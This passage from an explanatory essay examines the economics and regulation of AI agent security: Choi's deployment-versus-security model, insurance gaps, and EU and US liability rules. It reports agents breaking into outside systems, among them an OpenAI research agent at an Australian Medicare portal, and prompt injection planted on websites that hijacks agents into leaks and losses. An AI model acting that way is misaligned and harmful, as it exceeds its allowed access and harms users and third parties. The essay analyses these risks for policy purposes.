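Choi builds that choice into a model published in April 2026. A company decides how widely to deploy AI, *α*, and how much to spend on security, *d*. It takes as given the AI's capability *θ*, the severity of a breach *λ*, and its own readiness *μ*, which is higher if it has reorganised its work to make good use of AI. Its profit is

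(*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2 − [*α*/(*α* + *d*)] × *λαθ* − *d*.

The first term is the value of the work the AI does. The second is the cost of fitting AI into the organisation, which grows faster as deployment spreads. The third is the chance of a breach, *α*/(*α* + *d*), times the damage it would do, *λαθ*. The last is security spending.

For a given *α*, one more unit of *d* costs 1 and reduces the expected damage by *λα*²*θ*/(*α* + *d*)². The company should spend until the two are equal, which gives *d* = *α*(√(*λθ*) − 1). The chance of a breach is then 1/√(*λθ*) and the expected damage is *α*√(*λθ*), so damage and security spending together cost *α*(2√(*λθ*) − 1). Subtracting this from the first two terms leaves a profit of

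(*θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*))*α* − *α*²/2,

which is largest when

*α* = *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*).

The formula holds when *λθ* is at least 1. Below that, a breach would do too little harm to justify any security spending on AI. The formula reproduces the figures in Choi's paper. For example, it gives a deployment of 1 for a healthcare company with *θ*, *μ* and *λ* all equal to 2, compared with 4 if breaches were impossible.

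The table shows the best choices for a company with *μ* = 10 and *λ* = 4 as the AI improves.

| Capability *θ* | Deployment *α* | Security spending *d* | Chance of a breach | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 7 | 21 | 1 in 4 | 24.5 |
| 9 | 8 | 40 | 1 in 6 | 32 |

When capability rises from 1 to 4, each unit of deployment is worth 3 more but costs 4 more to secure, so the company deploys less and earns less. When capability rises from 4 to 9, each unit is worth 5 more and again costs 4 more to secure, so deployment recovers. Deployment is lowest when capability equals severity.

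A company that has the weakest system would lose money by upgrading to anything below a capability of 9. Choi calls this the "sandboxing trap". To illustrate it, Choi used IBM's figures on the cost of data breaches to set *λ* for several industries. With those values, retailers and industrial companies would accept an upgrade that financial and healthcare companies would refuse. Choi doesn't offer these results as estimates of what real companies do.

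### Adding the losses of outsiders

So far, *λ* has included only the company's own losses. If outsiders lose $1.25 for every dollar the company loses, including their losses raises *λ* from 4 to 9. At a capability of 4, the best deployment for the company and outsiders together is then 4 + 10 + 1 − 2√36 = 3, but the company still chooses 7 because it considers only its own losses.

The company spends 21 on security across 7 units of deployment, or 3 per unit. The best outcome for everyone would be to spend 15 across 3 units, or 5 per unit. The company therefore spends more than the ideal total but too little on each unit. Similarly, an operator with a very large security budget may be spending too little for the amount of access it has granted.

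Outsiders lose 35 in this example, more than the 24.5 the company earns. A regulator that could limit deployment but not control security spending would set the limit at 2, below the ideal 3, because the company would still spend too little on protecting each unit. But the model leaves out anything users gain beyond the price they pay, so it overstates the case for a limit where agents save people a lot of time.

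All these results assume that companies give more capable AI systems wider access. Choi presents this as a condition of the model and does not claim that it holds everywhere. OpenAI's agents fit it fairly well, since Atlas's successors have wider access than Atlas had. The paradox disappears if a company doesn't widen access as its AI improves. If access stayed at the level the system had at a capability of 1, the formula would become *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√*λ*, and deployment would rise from 8 to 11 to 16 as the AI improved. In the bicycle light errand, a more capable AI would still see only the messages from bicycle shops. The formula doesn't account for the errands that such a limit would prevent.

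More capable AI models also resist attacks better, as the 2026 tests show, whereas in Choi's model capability does nothing to stop a breach. Choi's model also leaves out attackers who adapt and competition between companies, and these two omissions make it too optimistic. Choi notes that competition could push companies to adopt systems that, according to the model, they should refuse.

Choi advises governments to require measures that contain a breach, such as separating data and limiting what each system may do, and to limit deployment as a fallback. A rule that only made companies spend more might do little to reduce the damage once an attacker got in. Containment can also pay for itself. In the example, cutting *λ* from 4 to 1 at a capability of 4 would raise deployment from 7 to 11 and profit from 24.5 to 60.5. A company may still leave part of the weakness in place, because rebuilding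 old systems gets more expensive the further it goes.

### Contracts and insurance

Users bear much of the loss today because terms like OpenAI's cap the developer's liability. Those terms don't bind outsiders, who can sue but first have to find out what happened and who caused it.

Insurance could in theory make operators more careful. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) quotes the US Department of Homeland Security's hope that insurers would offer more cover to companies that took preventive measures and base premiums on how well each company protected itself. Insurers can only do this if they can estimate the risk, and AI agents have a short record of claims. CBS News reports that Anthropic told investors it may not be able to insure itself adequately against lawsuits over harm from its models, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to pay after a catastrophe.

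In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. An operator without cover has to pay for harm out of its own assets, which gives it a reason to be careful, but only up to the value of those assets. Victims bear any loss beyond that.

### The new European rules

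Companies that sell AI systems in the European Union face stricter liability rules from 9 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets a person harmed by a defective product claim compensation without showing that its maker was careless. Software counts as a product, even when it runs in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. The developer stays liable if a hacker exploited the defect, or if it failed to supply a necessary security update. It can't limit this liability by contract, so a cap like OpenAI's would not apply.

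The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty may have to show only that a defect was likely, without explaining how the AI system works.

But the directive covers only some kinds of harm.

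| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Destroys the only copy of a user's family photos | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Destroys files the user also needs for work | No |
| Leaks the user's private messages | No, though she may have a claim under data protection law |
| Pays too much for a bicycle light | No, because this is a purely financial loss |
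| Breaks into another company's computers | No, because only people can claim |

Planted instructions mostly lead to leaks and financial losses, so the directive does little about the main risk of connecting an agent to a mailbox. The directive also exempts free software developed outside any business. That may protect the makers of OpenClaw, but not a company that builds OpenClaw into something it sells.

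The revised EU Product Liability Directive will also take time to have an effect. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Giving an existing chatbot the ability to make payments might qualify, since it can change both the product's purpose and its risks. Each member state must also write the directive into its own law. In August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and as of 4 December Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

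Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security duties in advance. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). From December 2027 they must also design products to be secure and deal with flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

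The Act covers AI assistants unevenly. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that it covers programs installed on a device, along with the remote computing they depend on, but not software used only through a browser. An assistant's desktop app would therefore probably fall under the Act, but its website version would not. The Act also applies only to products on the market, so it would not have made OpenAI report its research agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal any sooner.

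The European Commission proposed a law specifically on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 amid worries about over-regulation, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Britain may follow the product approach. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products, but does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

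In the United States, Congress had passed no law on the subject by early December 2026. That month, the publication Transformer reported on a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Unlike the European directive, the draft is aimed at cases like Hugging Face's, in which an agent harms an outsider that never used the agent.

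### Would heavier liability help?

Opponents of heavier liability argue that it would slow the adoption of useful products. Liability does reduce deployment in Choi's model, where a company that had to pay for all the outside losses in the example would cut its deployment from 7 to 3. In the model this is an improvement, because the deployment it cuts did more harm than good. Real courts can't measure harm that precisely, and a developer that fears unpredictable verdicts may also hold back worthwhile products.

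However, a company can respond to liability by narrowing what its agents can reach. If the company in the example paid for all outside losses but kept the agent's access at the level of the weakest system, it would deploy 9 units, more than the 7 it deploys without liability. The true number would be lower because narrow access makes an agent less useful. Liability could also increase demand if people who now keep agents out of their accounts knew that someone would repay their losses. The European lawmakers expect their directive to encourage the use of AI for similar reasons, though they have an interest in presenting it that way.

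The other main objection is that large companies would gain an advantage. A company the size of Anthropic can pay lawyers and survive a lost case that would bankrupt a start-up. But damages tend to grow with the number of people harmed, so a company with 10,000 users should expect to pay far less than one with 100 million. Fixed duties, such as paperwork and risk assessments, are harder on small companies, and the Cyber Resilience Act has no exemption based on size. The main danger for a small company is one very large claim, which is why the shortage of insurance matters. Exempting small companies would leave their victims without compensation and encourage companies with little to lose to offer the riskiest products.

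Chan is more confident in the market. Private companies led the way in encrypting traffic between browsers and websites, partly because better processors made encryption cheaper, and demand for security rises after well-known failures. He thinks governments should for now mostly monitor AI agents, for example by having consumer agencies test new ones. But he expects the market to do less about risks that many companies share. If several businesses use the same agent to manage their stock, one instruction planted on a supplier's website could hijack the agent at all of them, and customers rarely consider that risk when they choose an agent.

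Liability works best when the victim knows about the harm and can trace it. Even a user who discovers that her agent leaked an email may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. But when an agent breaks into another company, the break-in can leave records on both sides, the victim can afford a lawyer, and the developer was in a much better position to prevent it. The case for heavier liability is therefore strongest for unintended attacks on outsiders, although the European directive does not let companies claim for them.
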